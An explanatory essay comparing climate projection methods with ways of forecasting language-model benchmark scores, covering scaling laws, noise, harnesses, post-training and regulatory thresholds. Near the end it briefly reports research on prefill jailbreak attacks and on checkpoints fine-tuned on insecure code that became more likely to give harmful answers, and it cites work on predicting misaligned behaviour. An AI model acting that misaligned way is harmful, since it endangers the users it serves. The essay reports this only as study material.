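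For the third test, they used saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, from the first 80,000 steps of training. They fitted curves to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error was 2.4 points with their measures, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute alone. Their measures gave the most accurate predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, they were 6.9 points off, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right.

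This method resembles downscaling in structure because it keeps many measurements and learns which ones matter for the result. The expert solution supplies the local information, as weather station records do in statistical downscaling. However, climate scientists apply the learned relation to a simulated future, whereas the rankings require an existing language model. Forecasting a larger model would also require predicting its measures in advance. Patel and colleagues showed that the measures follow smooth curves within single training runs, but did not show that they do so across model sizes.

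### Regression across many models

Researchers who can't train models can still compare released ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects results for 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. A family is a set of models with the same training recipe but different sizes, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

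Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. The researchers used principal component analysis, a technique that replaces many related measurements with a few weighted sums. The first sum, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%. They call these sums capabilities and relate them to compute and to a new, harder test in two formulas:

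capabilities = θ × log(compute) + ν

score on the new test = *S*(β × capabilities + α)

*S* is a logistic function, like the S-shaped curves in the other methods. Each family has its own θ and ν, because some training recipes get more ability out of the same compute, but β and α are the same for all families. Suppose one family needs 10²² operations to reach a general ability of 3 and another needs 10²³. The formulas predict the same score on the new test for a model from either family that reaches 3.

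Models can be compared at the same level of general ability, much as climate projections are compared at the same level of warming, even if they reached it by different routes. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss works less well when their training data differ.

Within a model family, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. Ruan and colleagues also report accurate predictions for harder tests. For example, they used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, a system that carries out a task over several steps. Programming ability was especially important for the agent predictions. They also predicted how much a model would benefit from reasoning step by step before answering.

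This method has the same structure as an emergent constraint, because both rely on a regression across many related models. Scores on simple tests correspond to the springtime snow feedback, and the score on a harder test corresponds to the snow feedback under future warming.

The two methods use the regression differently. Climate scientists compare their models with an observation of the real climate to find out which are more credible. The AI forecaster uses one language model's simple scores to predict its other scores, so the forecaster doesn't need an outside observation to choose between models.

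Both also rely on cases that are not independent. The 77 models come from only 21 families, and some families share training data or start from the same parent model, so they provide much less evidence than 77 unrelated models would. A relation between coding scores and agent scores is more credible than an arbitrary one because many agents have to write code or commands. This mechanism is plausible but has not been established. Climate scientists ask for similar support before they trust an emergent constraint.

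The dominance of general ability also matters when interpreting the rank correlation of 0.81 from expert solutions. If models that do well on four reasoning tests usually do well on two others, their scores on the four might already predict their ranking on the other two well. Patel and colleagues' main comparison includes only methods based on loss, so it doesn't show how much their measures add to the scores on the four tests.

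### Training a small model on the task

Running a regional climate model is different because it adds a new calculation for the place of interest. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) proposes something comparable for language models. It covers tasks where small models do no better than guessing, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

Fine-tuning a small model on examples of the task can raise its score above guessing. Snell's team found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in smaller models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even smaller ones. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, fitted a formula to this shift, and extrapolated to a model without fine-tuning. The following numbers are invented.

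| Examples used for fine-tuning | Pretraining loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| Almost none (extrapolated) | about 2.2 |

If a scaling law predicts that the next model will have a loss of 2.1, the forecaster would expect that model to have the ability without fine-tuning. Snell's team tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on which large models already did well. In some cases, small models were enough to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

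Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a related effect. Adding GSM8K practice problems in the last stage of pretraining improved the results of an 8-billion-parameter model by 24% but hardly changed those of the 405-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that task-specific training gives a small model an ability that a larger one acquires anyway. It doesn't show that the two models solve the problems in the same way.

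Predicting task scores by fine-tuning partly resembles regional climate modelling in structure. Both start from the output of a more general model and use extra computing to study one part of the problem in detail. But a regional model calculates the same climate more finely, using much the same physics, whereas fine-tuning changes the language model. The forecaster then has to extrapolate to estimate what would have happened without the change, a step that regional modelling doesn't have.

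### Access and untested tasks

A university or government agency may not be able to use these methods, even when the procedure is public. The table lists what each method requires and the main gaps in its tests.

| Method | What an outsider may lack | Tasks still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in the work of Bhagia and colleagues | The company's training data and recipe, and the compute to train a ladder | Written answers, programming and agents |
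| Direct fit by Krajewski and colleagues | A long series of training runs with the same data | Agents, and any task after further training such as reinforcement learning |
| NEUNEU by Hu and colleagues | Token probabilities and scores from the first part of the run | Any task without a fixed set of answers |
| Expert solutions, as used by Patel and colleagues | The model's full probabilities at each token, and good solutions | Agents, open-ended writing and long documents |
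| Regression by Ruan and colleagues | The compute used for company models, if the aim is to forecast the next one | Agent tasks unlike those in the two collections they used |
| Fine-tuning by Snell's team | Small models from the same family as the future one | Tasks with no suitable training examples |

The regression across public models is the easiest for an outsider to use, because it can start from published scores alone. But published scores exist only for finished models, so predicting a future model also requires knowing how efficiently the company turns compute into ability, and companies often don't disclose their compute. The simple tests also stop being useful once every new model gets nearly all the questions right.

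The tests of multi-step prediction are also easier than they may appear. The ladder experiment scored each answer option separately, by the probability the model assigned to its text. When Bhagia and colleagues instead listed the options and asked for a letter, the small models scored no better than chance. To predict the MMLU score in that format, the researchers needed results from the two large models themselves, covering about the first half of one model's training and the first quarter of the other's.

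For hard reasoning problems, there is better evidence for ranking models than for forecasting their scores. Patel and colleagues ranked existing models on competition mathematics and programming, but their 18-fold forecast of scores used easier multiple-choice tests. On the hard problems, they extrapolated only their own measures. A company that wants to know whether its next model could complete a week-long software project would have to combine several untested steps: predicting the measures for a larger model, converting them into a score, and allowing for the effects of post-training and the harness.

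## How can a local projection or a task prediction be tested in advance?

Town planners can't wait until 2090 to find out whether a downscaling method works, and an AI developer wants to know whether a task prediction is reliable before paying for the training run. Both can test their method on a case whose outcome they already know, but the test is useful only if that case is about as hard to predict as the real one.

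### The perfect-model test

Researchers usually check a statistical downscaling method by fitting it to some past years and predicting others. This shows whether the method works in today's climate, but not whether it will work in a warmer one. *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*, from GFDL, a NOAA laboratory that develops climate models, contrasts this practice with a "perfect model" design. In that design, researchers treat a detailed simulation as the real world, despite its errors, so they have "observations" of the future to check the method against.

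The laboratory's researchers tested the daily maximum temperature in the United States as follows:

1. Run a global model with 25 km cells for 1979–2008, and for 2086–2095 with high emissions.
2. Blur the daily maps by averaging them over 200 km cells, each covering 64 of the original ones.
3. Fit the downscaling method so that it recovers the detailed maps of the past from the blurred ones.
4. Apply the fitted method to the blurred maps of the future.
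5. Compare the results with the detailed maps of the future, which played no part in the fit.

The method is related to quantile mapping and connects the ranked values with straight lines. The table shows the results, averaged over land, for two versions of the future.

| | 1979–2008 | Future, 5.0 °C warmer | Future, 7.2 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the blurred maps | 1.51 °C | 1.50 °C | 1.47 °C |
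| Share of this error that downscaling removed | about 50% | about 40% | about 30% |
| Increase in the remaining error since 1979–2008 | – | 18.5% | 38.6% |

Blurring removes about the same amount of detail in all three cases, so the larger errors in the future come from the fitted relation. The error rises by about 4% per degree over the first 5 °C of warming and by about 9% per degree after that.

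The relation held well in winter and over much of the central United States, where errors grew by less than 10%. It failed most clearly in summer and near coasts. At one point near Miami, the average error reached 7.3 °C in the warmer future. Errors grew by less than 15% in Iowa but became more than five times as large on the coast around Miami, even though Iowa warmed about 3 °C more than south-eastern Florida. The amount of warming is therefore a poor guide to where the method will fail.

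A better guide is whether the future temperatures lie outside the range used for the fit, which a forecaster can check without knowing the outcome. A 200 km cell on the coast includes some sea, so its temperature varies little and modest warming takes it beyond anything in the past data. A similar problem arises in summer. The researchers fitted each month separately and included two weeks on either side, which adds some warmer days to the April fit but rarely helps in the hottest month.

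The blurred maps come from the same simulation as the detailed ones, so this test leaves out the errors of a real global model, such as a rain belt in the wrong place. The results above also apply to only one method, but Stoner, Hayhoe and colleagues (2017) used the same design to test four other common techniques, including two forms of quantile mapping.

### A finished training run as the future

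A developer can run a similar test with existing language models. The developer sets aside a large model's scores, fits the method only to smaller models or to the early part of the large model's training, and compares the prediction with the actual scores. Bhagia's ladder of small models was tested this way.

The AI version of this test has one advantage over the climate version, because the large model's scores are real results instead of simulated ones. But a forecaster who already knows those scores may, even unintentionally, choose a formula or a set of benchmarks that fits them. OpenAI avoided this problem by registering its coding predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

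How far the test extrapolates also matters. If the next model will use 100 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, a test that extrapolates by a factor of five is too easy, like testing a downscaling method at 1 °C of warming and then using it at 5 °C.

### Why random hold-outs flatter a method

The simplest way to choose test cases is at random. Suppose a forecaster has scores for three sizes of Llama 2 and randomly sets aside the middle one. The other two had the same training data and recipe, so the forecaster only has to interpolate between similar models. A company planning a new family of models has no such similar models to work from.

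This problem is older than large language models. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that BERT, a language model, made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on one task when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, but only 45% fewer on newly collected text of the same kind. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy fell from 90% to 72.5%. Even splits designed to be difficult sometimes overestimated performance on new text.

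Predictions for stronger models are especially prone to error. Some methods estimate a model's benchmark score from a small share of the questions, which they choose and weight using other models' results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested several such methods by fitting them to weaker models and applying them to the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than a plain average over randomly chosen questions.

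*DISCO* (2025) presents another method of this kind. When the test set consisted of every tenth model, the method beat scoring a random set of questions by 6.5 percentage points. That advantage shrank to 1.8 points when every test model was at least 8 points more accurate than the models used for the fit. *DISCO* describes such a gap as unrealistic because the accuracies of old and new models usually overlap, and it reports an advantage of 7.1 points with the models split by date. This is a good defence for evaluating ordinary new releases, but a company that wants to predict the performance of its strongest model yet may face such a gap.

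Holding out whole models and datasets keeps close relatives of the test cases out of the fit, but the result of a single test can still depend on luck. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting misaligned behaviour from a model's training data. It measures accuracy as the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The main test held out the five strongest models and nine datasets, and the method scored about 0.80. The researchers then drew 200 random test sets, each time excluding the test models and datasets from the fit. The median score was 0.82, but single draws ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, mainly because some combinations of model and dataset were harder to predict than others.

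Forecasters should therefore report a method's accuracy separately for each kind of novelty. When Hu and colleagues did this, logistic loss-to-score curves had errors about four times as large for new model families as for new random seeds. Patel and colleagues held out two tasks at a time in their ranking test but scored the rankings on all 18 models, including the 60% they had used to choose their measures. Their result is therefore good evidence about new tasks but weaker evidence about new models.

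### Pattern scaling against deep networks

To find out whether a complicated method is worth using, a forecaster has to compare it with a simple one, because even a demanding hold-out can't show this. Lütjens and colleagues made this comparison on ClimateBench, a standard dataset for climate emulators, where deep networks had the best reputation. An earlier test of pattern scaling on the same data was unfair because it used the true global temperatures from the test period, which the other methods didn't receive.

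Lütjens's team gave pattern scaling only the cumulative emissions of carbon dioxide. They used a linear function to convert these emissions into the global temperature that the method needs. They compared pattern scaling, which has 28,000 parameters, with neural networks including ClimaX, which has 108 million. Each method predicted average conditions for 2080–2100 in a scenario with intermediate emissions. The table shows the errors in the local patterns. These errors can be compared only within a row.

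| Variable | Pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

Pattern scaling had lower errors on three of the four variables. It had higher errors on the fourth, which depends strongly on aerosols, a factor this version leaves out. When the researchers also counted errors in the global averages and a combined measure, each method did better in six of the twelve comparisons.

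The rainfall result was surprising because local rainfall doesn't change linearly with global temperature. Lütjens and colleagues suspected internal variability as the cause. ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario, and a flexible network may learn the remaining fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions.

To test this, they used a German climate model with 50 runs per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a smaller network on averages of between one and 50 runs, and compared both with the average of all 50. Pattern scaling predicted rainfall better with three runs, the two were about equal with six, and the network was better with more. With all 50, the network's typical error was 0.075 mm a day, against 0.079 for pattern scaling. Pattern scaling predicted temperature better however many runs they averaged. With all 50, its error was 0.10 °C, against 0.14 °C for the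 network.

A standard formula explains why the ranking can change:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over many training sets, and variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. A straight line has a large bias if the true relation is curved, but noise in the data hardly changes its predictions. A network can have less bias because it can fit the curve, but it has more variance because it also fits the noise. The numbers in the table are invented and assume that variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

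| Runs averaged | Straight line: bias² + variance | Network: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 50 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The evidence that the network predicts rainfall better is weaker than the evidence that pattern scaling predicts temperature better. The difference on rainfall is small, and the researchers stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped falling, which gave it a slight advantage. The network also did better on rainfall in some draws of three runs, so the original ranking could have been due to chance. Emissions in the test scenario were between those of lower and higher scenarios in the training data, so neither method had to extrapolate.

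### Noise in task scores

Language model developers rarely have 50 runs of anything. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to measure noise. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. They then compared the resulting differences in score with the fluctuations near the end of a single run:

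noise = standard deviation of the score over the last saved versions ÷ average score

Across benchmarks, this measure accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from different initial parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from different data orders. A developer can therefore estimate noise without training extra models. But the measure would probably miss the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because a model that never learned a skill can have a steady score of zero.

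Noise limits how accurate a prediction can be. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 saved versions, so a prediction within 0.1 points of the final score owes most of that precision to luck. Heineman and colleagues confirmed Bhagia's link between noise and prediction error on 30 benchmarks with a 13-billion-parameter model, though with a weaker correlation of 0.65. Four benchmarks had similar errors of 2 to 3% but different amounts of noise, and the researchers have more confidence in the predictions for the less noisy ones.

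Noise matters most when models have similar scores, so the researchers also measured signal, defined as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models' scores correctly showed which of two training datasets was better for a larger model.

One way to improve the ratio is to replace the usual score with task loss, measured in bits per byte of text. Each cell in the table gives the result with the usual score, then with task loss.

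| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Prediction error at 13 billion parameters | Correct choices between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 11.9% → 1.9% | 51% → 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 38.6% → 5.9% | 46% → 77% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 4.3% → 0.4% | 89% → 92% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.6% → 27.8% | 60% → 62% |

Choosing data by small models' usual scores worked no better than chance for the two mathematics benchmarks. Using the loss instead greatly improved predictions for those benchmarks but made them much worse for SQuAD, a reading test. A forecaster who uses the loss still has to convert it into a score.

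Developers can also reduce noise by averaging several saved versions of each small model, which lowered the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Adding questions doesn't always help. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test, and using it improved the accuracy of choices between datasets by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the noisy subjects contain many mislabelled answers.

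### A procedure for testing predictions

These results suggest a procedure that works for local projections and task predictions alike:

1. Hold out whole groups. For a language model, this means new families, datasets and tasks, and models as far beyond the fitted ones as the real target will be. For a climate method, it means a warmer period or a different kind of forcing.
2. Measure the noise in the data used for the fit and in the results used for the test, with repeated runs if possible. Treat differences smaller than the noise as ties.
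3. Compare the method with a simple baseline that receives the same information, such as pattern scaling, a logistic curve or the average past score.
4. Count how often the stated ranges contain the result. Ten predictions are too few. Even if an 80% range is exactly right, it will typically contain anywhere from seven to nine of ten independent results. With a hundred predictions, the typical count is 76 to 84.
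5. State the range of validity, including the largest extrapolation in the test and the changes that would require a new fit.

A forecaster should report the width of the ranges along with the count, because a range from 0 to 100% always contains the score.

### A published prediction put through the procedure

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the benchmark score that developers can reach after post-training, given the amount of compute used in pretraining. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve, which they call a capability boundary, that should lie above 98% of the models at any level of compute. The main data come from a public leaderboard of thousands of open-weight models.

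The researchers divided the models into four periods by date, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table compares their work with the procedure.

| Check | What Zhang and colleagues did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups held out | Tested on later models, and separately on new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3 | Good for time and family, but no test at higher compute |
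| Noise | Used a high percentile instead of the maximum, to limit the effect of outliers | Partial, because the fit takes each model's score as exact |
| Simple baseline | Compared the curve with a constant that ignores compute | Done |
| Coverage | Counted how many later models fell below the curve | Done |
| Range of validity | Limited the main test to levels of compute found in both periods, and warned that new training methods could raise the boundary | Stated |

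The curve modestly beat the constant baseline. On later models, the share below the curve missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the constant. Much of the curve's apparent accuracy therefore doesn't depend on knowing compute.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. This is a weak test, because only 2% of models should be above the curve. If the share is 2 points too low, twice as many models as intended are above the curve. If it is 2 points too high, none are, and the curve could be far above any score that developers can reach. The researchers therefore also used a penalty that grows with the distance between each score and the curve. This penalty was about 21% lower for the curve than for the constant.

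The clearest failure was on the hardest problems in MATH, where too many later models exceeded the boundary. The researchers also fitted a formula that includes the release date. In this formula, the boundary on these problems for models with 13 billion parameters rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so a prediction for mathematics that uses compute alone is soon out of date. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the boundary rises only from 15% to 52%.

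Zhang and colleagues also estimate that 10²⁴ operations are enough to reach 54% on the hard MATH problems. The estimate comes from a fit to all periods together, so no later models remained to test it. A developer who used 54% as the target for a new model would probably aim too low.

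## Where does the comparison mislead?

In the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the mathematics scores that models of a given size could reach rose steeply as developers improved their methods. Regional climate has no similar trend, since at 2 °C of global warming, summers in Spain will be about equally hot whether the world gets there in 2040 or 2060. People who use the climate analogy to reason about AI can easily overlook this difference and several others, and some of the resulting mistakes affect policy.

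### Twelve scores for one model

A model's score can change greatly while its pretraining loss stays fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives an extreme case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

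| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve cells use the same model, so the pretraining loss is the same in each. Reasoning effort controls how much the model computes before it acts. More effort mostly helped in the Standard harness but made little difference in the other. A forecaster who knew the exact loss but not the harness or effort setting could still be wrong by 82 points.

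OpenAI had drawn attention to this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score was still about eight times Sol's.

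Climate impacts also depend on more than the average temperature. The same heatwave, for example, kills fewer people in a city with air conditioning. But a city takes years to install air conditioning, while a tester can change a model's harness in an afternoon, so a curve fitted to predict scores from loss may soon be out of date.

A forecaster also can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed amount to every model's score. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models straight after pretraining on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They adapted two existing harnesses so that the models could continue a written record of an agent's work, and gave each model the first few steps. Switching from one harness to the other raised one model's success rate from 21.9% to 33.0% and lowered another's from 7.4% to 4.0%.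 The six models ranked similarly under both harnesses, with a rank correlation of about 0.89.

The number of attempts matters too. With the first harness, the second of those models solved 24.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but it solved none of them on all eight attempts. The first figure may matter to a company that can check answers automatically, but a company that can't needs a model that solves the same problem reliably.

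### Chess models after reinforcement learning

Post-training could in principle make pretraining loss irrelevant. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the opposite in chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They trained models in three stages:

1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in human games.
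2. In fine-tuning, the models learned to write out possible continuations of a puzzle before choosing a move.
3. In reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They summarised the results in one formula:

score = *f*(pretraining loss) + slope × log₁₀(*C*/*C*_ref)

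Here *C* is the compute for reinforcement learning and *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function *f* gives the score at the reference amount, and the slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in *C*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a low loss scores 40% at the reference amount and has a slope of 8 points, while a model with a higher loss scores 30% and has a slope of 5. With a hundredth of the reference compute, they would score 24% and 20%, so more reinforcement learning would widen the gap left by pretraining from 4 points to 10.

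In the experiments, the rank correlation between low loss and a high score was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10,000 times as much. Before reinforcement learning, loss predicted the score less precisely. The slope tended to be steeper for models that had seen more pretraining data, though Shen and colleagues call this a local trend, because slopes flatten when a model has solved most of the puzzles.

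This is good evidence that post-training need not break the link between loss and results. But every model in the experiment had the same post-training recipe and was pretrained on the same game used in the test. The scores also measured only first-attempt success. For the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. Part of its effect was to make the models more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve.

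Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics using 14 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model. All 14 came from one main training run, in which the loss fell as the amount of text grew, so the experiment can't show whether the loss or the amount of text mattered.

### Checkpoints of a larger model

Evidence from a 30-billion-parameter model seems to contradict the chess result. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, scored 23 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model on 22 benchmarks, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data and scored it on a second set of benchmarks. In the first group, the checkpoint that ranked first before fine-tuning ranked third afterwards, and the one that ranked sixth moved up to first.

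| Checkpoints | Rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning | Rank correlation between training steps and score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 earlier ones | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 later ones | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The last column follows from the published steps and scores. The benchmarks were poor at ranking the later checkpoints, but the amount of pretraining ranked them almost perfectly. If the loss fell steadily during pretraining, as it usually does, it would have ranked them well too. The study therefore casts more doubt on early benchmark scores than on loss as a guide to post-training.

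The benchmark scores of the later checkpoints also differed by only 1.2 points, so a little noise could have changed their order. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, and they didn't use reinforcement learning. Their practical conclusion still seems right. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the model's benchmark average before fine-tuning stayed near 61%, while its average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3% to 66.8%. A developer who looked only at the average before fine-tuning might have stopped training too early.

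*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious exception. The researchers tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open language model, on prompts where copying a pattern gives the wrong answer. For example, three sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3 are followed by a sum with the answer 8. The model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its results on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout.

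These swings could also matter after post-training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two checkpoints on mathematics and tested them on difficult science questions. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, and the one taken after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). They chose these two checkpoints because one did well on their pattern tests and the other did badly, so the typical difference between neighbouring checkpoints is probably smaller.

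The chess models were trained on puzzles and tested on similar ones, while the OLMo3 checkpoints were trained on mathematics and tested on other sciences. Loss may predict well how much a model gains from training on a task, but predict less well how much of that gain transfers to different tasks.

A developer can supplement the loss with a direct test. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better afterwards. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites similar evidence, but also a finding that high scores after fine-tuning can be followed by worse results after reinforcement learning.

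### An unfinished map

Climate scientists can map every region of the Earth, but nobody can make a complete list of tasks for language models. A table of benchmark results therefore can't show how much is missing, as a temperature map with a few blank areas can. Regional warming also has to average out to global warming, while task scores don't have to average out to any overall figure.

Testers also change the list of benchmarks in response to results, whereas climate scientists don't remove a region from the global mean once it has warmed. ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of its test, and ARC Prize states that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Such changes make averages over benchmarks hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 95% on five tests and 25% on five others, for an average of 60%. If testers replace the five easy tests with new ones on which it scores 5%, the average drops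 to 15%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Even a long list of tests may miss an important change. Qin and colleagues tracked their own 30-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found periods when its performance as an agent changed but its scores on conventional benchmarks barely did. Its largest gain came when they added records of agents' work and longer texts to the training data. During that stage, its success rate on the software problems rose from 10.2% to 27.3%. They made both changes together, so they can't tell which caused the improvement.

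### Experiments that only insiders can run

Climate scientists have one Earth and can't rerun the twentieth century with less coal, whereas AI developers can train a hundred small models that differ in a single respect. It might therefore seem that AI developers should understand their systems better than climate scientists understand the climate.

At full scale, however, developers are in much the same position as climate scientists. A full training run takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours, and *No Second Run* reports that most projects have the budget for only one. The researchers stopped two pilot runs early and improved the recipe. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score was 47.8% in the first pilot, 52.0% in the second and 56.8% in the main run. But they changed the data and several settings together, so they can't tell how much each change contributed. Climate scientists,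 by contrast, have full-size models that they can run 40 times with the same forcing.

Outsiders can track global temperature more easily than pretraining loss. Several organisations publish global temperature records, and anyone can compare them with old projections. AI companies rarely publish the loss curves of their largest models. OpenAI included one in its GPT-4 report, but gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's and did not disclose the model's size. Even if every company published its loss, the figures would be hard to compare, because companies use different tokenizers and held-out text.

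Wen and colleagues could study OLMo3 because its developers had, unusually, released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. A company's statement that its loss followed the predicted curve is much weaker evidence, since outsiders can't check it or look for swings that the curve doesn't show.

### AI futures by level

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the policy researcher Nicklas Berild Lundblad proposes that governments borrow the idea of warming levels from climate reports, which describe a world that is one, two or three degrees warmer. A report on AI could describe worlds that differ in the share of jobs displaced, the length of tasks that AI can do alone, and the share of benchmarks that change over time. Governments could then set limits, for example on how many jobs AI displaces within a certain period.

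The proposal is useful because people can plan for a level of AI capability without agreeing on when it will arrive. An education ministry could ask what schools should teach if AI can do a week of office work unaided, even if its advisers disagree by ten years about the date.

But Lundblad's measures come from different links of the chain. Task length is a kind of task score, whereas job losses are an effect of AI in use and also depend on wages, laws and customers. Using job losses to define a level is like defining a climate scenario by its flood damage. Two countries with the same AI systems could be at different levels, and a government couldn't tell whether low job losses meant weak AI or slow adoption.

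A warming level is useful because regional temperatures at 2 °C are similar across many emissions scenarios. Nobody has shown that the length of the tasks an AI system can complete determines its other abilities as closely. Two systems that can both complete week-long programming tasks might differ greatly in biology or persuasion. A capability level based on task length would also have to specify the harness and the required success rate. A system that finishes week-long tasks half the time may be useful to a programmer who can test its work but not to a hospital.

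Lundblad anticipates the objection that forecasting technology sounds fatalistic, because people control it more than they control the climate. He replies that once countries compete over a technology, no single government can easily change the technology's long-term course. This difficulty is a reason to prepare for several levels, but it also makes his suggested limits harder to enforce.

### Thresholds for compute and for capability

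Lawmakers have already had to choose a measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on its developer. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

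Compute has practical advantages as a legal measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and the amount doesn't depend on how a test is worded. But the analogy wrongly suggests that a limit on compute works like a carbon budget. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same global warming no matter who emits it or when, whereas developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. A model trained just below a fixed compute limit next year will probably be more capable than one trained just below it this year.

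The threshold is also a weak indicator of any particular danger. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter, a model at California's threshold would have a loss only about 0.03 nats lower than one at the EU's. That difference could raise a score by several points where the loss-to-score curve is steep, but would change it very little where the curve is flat.

A capability threshold applies to the danger itself. For example, a company might add safeguards once a model can substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon. But a developer can check such a threshold only on a model that already exists, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. If a rule took effect at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, it would apply to GPT-6 Astra in one harness but not in the other. Such a rule therefore has to require testing with the best tools and settings that users could realistically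 find, and retesting when better ones appear.

The two kinds of threshold work best together. Compute can determine which developers have to test their models, and the test results can determine which safeguards the models need. California's law partly does this by requiring the largest developers it covers to publish how they set and assess capability thresholds.

### Foreseeable dangers and unknowable progress

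A company that can forecast its model's loss may still fail to foresee a dangerous ability, and the good record of loss predictions can make people overconfident about this. OpenAI did predict most of GPT-4's coding results in advance. But many dangerous abilities involve long tasks in which small models always fail, and the relation between loss and behaviour can be erratic. Wen and colleagues took checkpoints from one training run and fine-tuned them on insecure computer code. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer.

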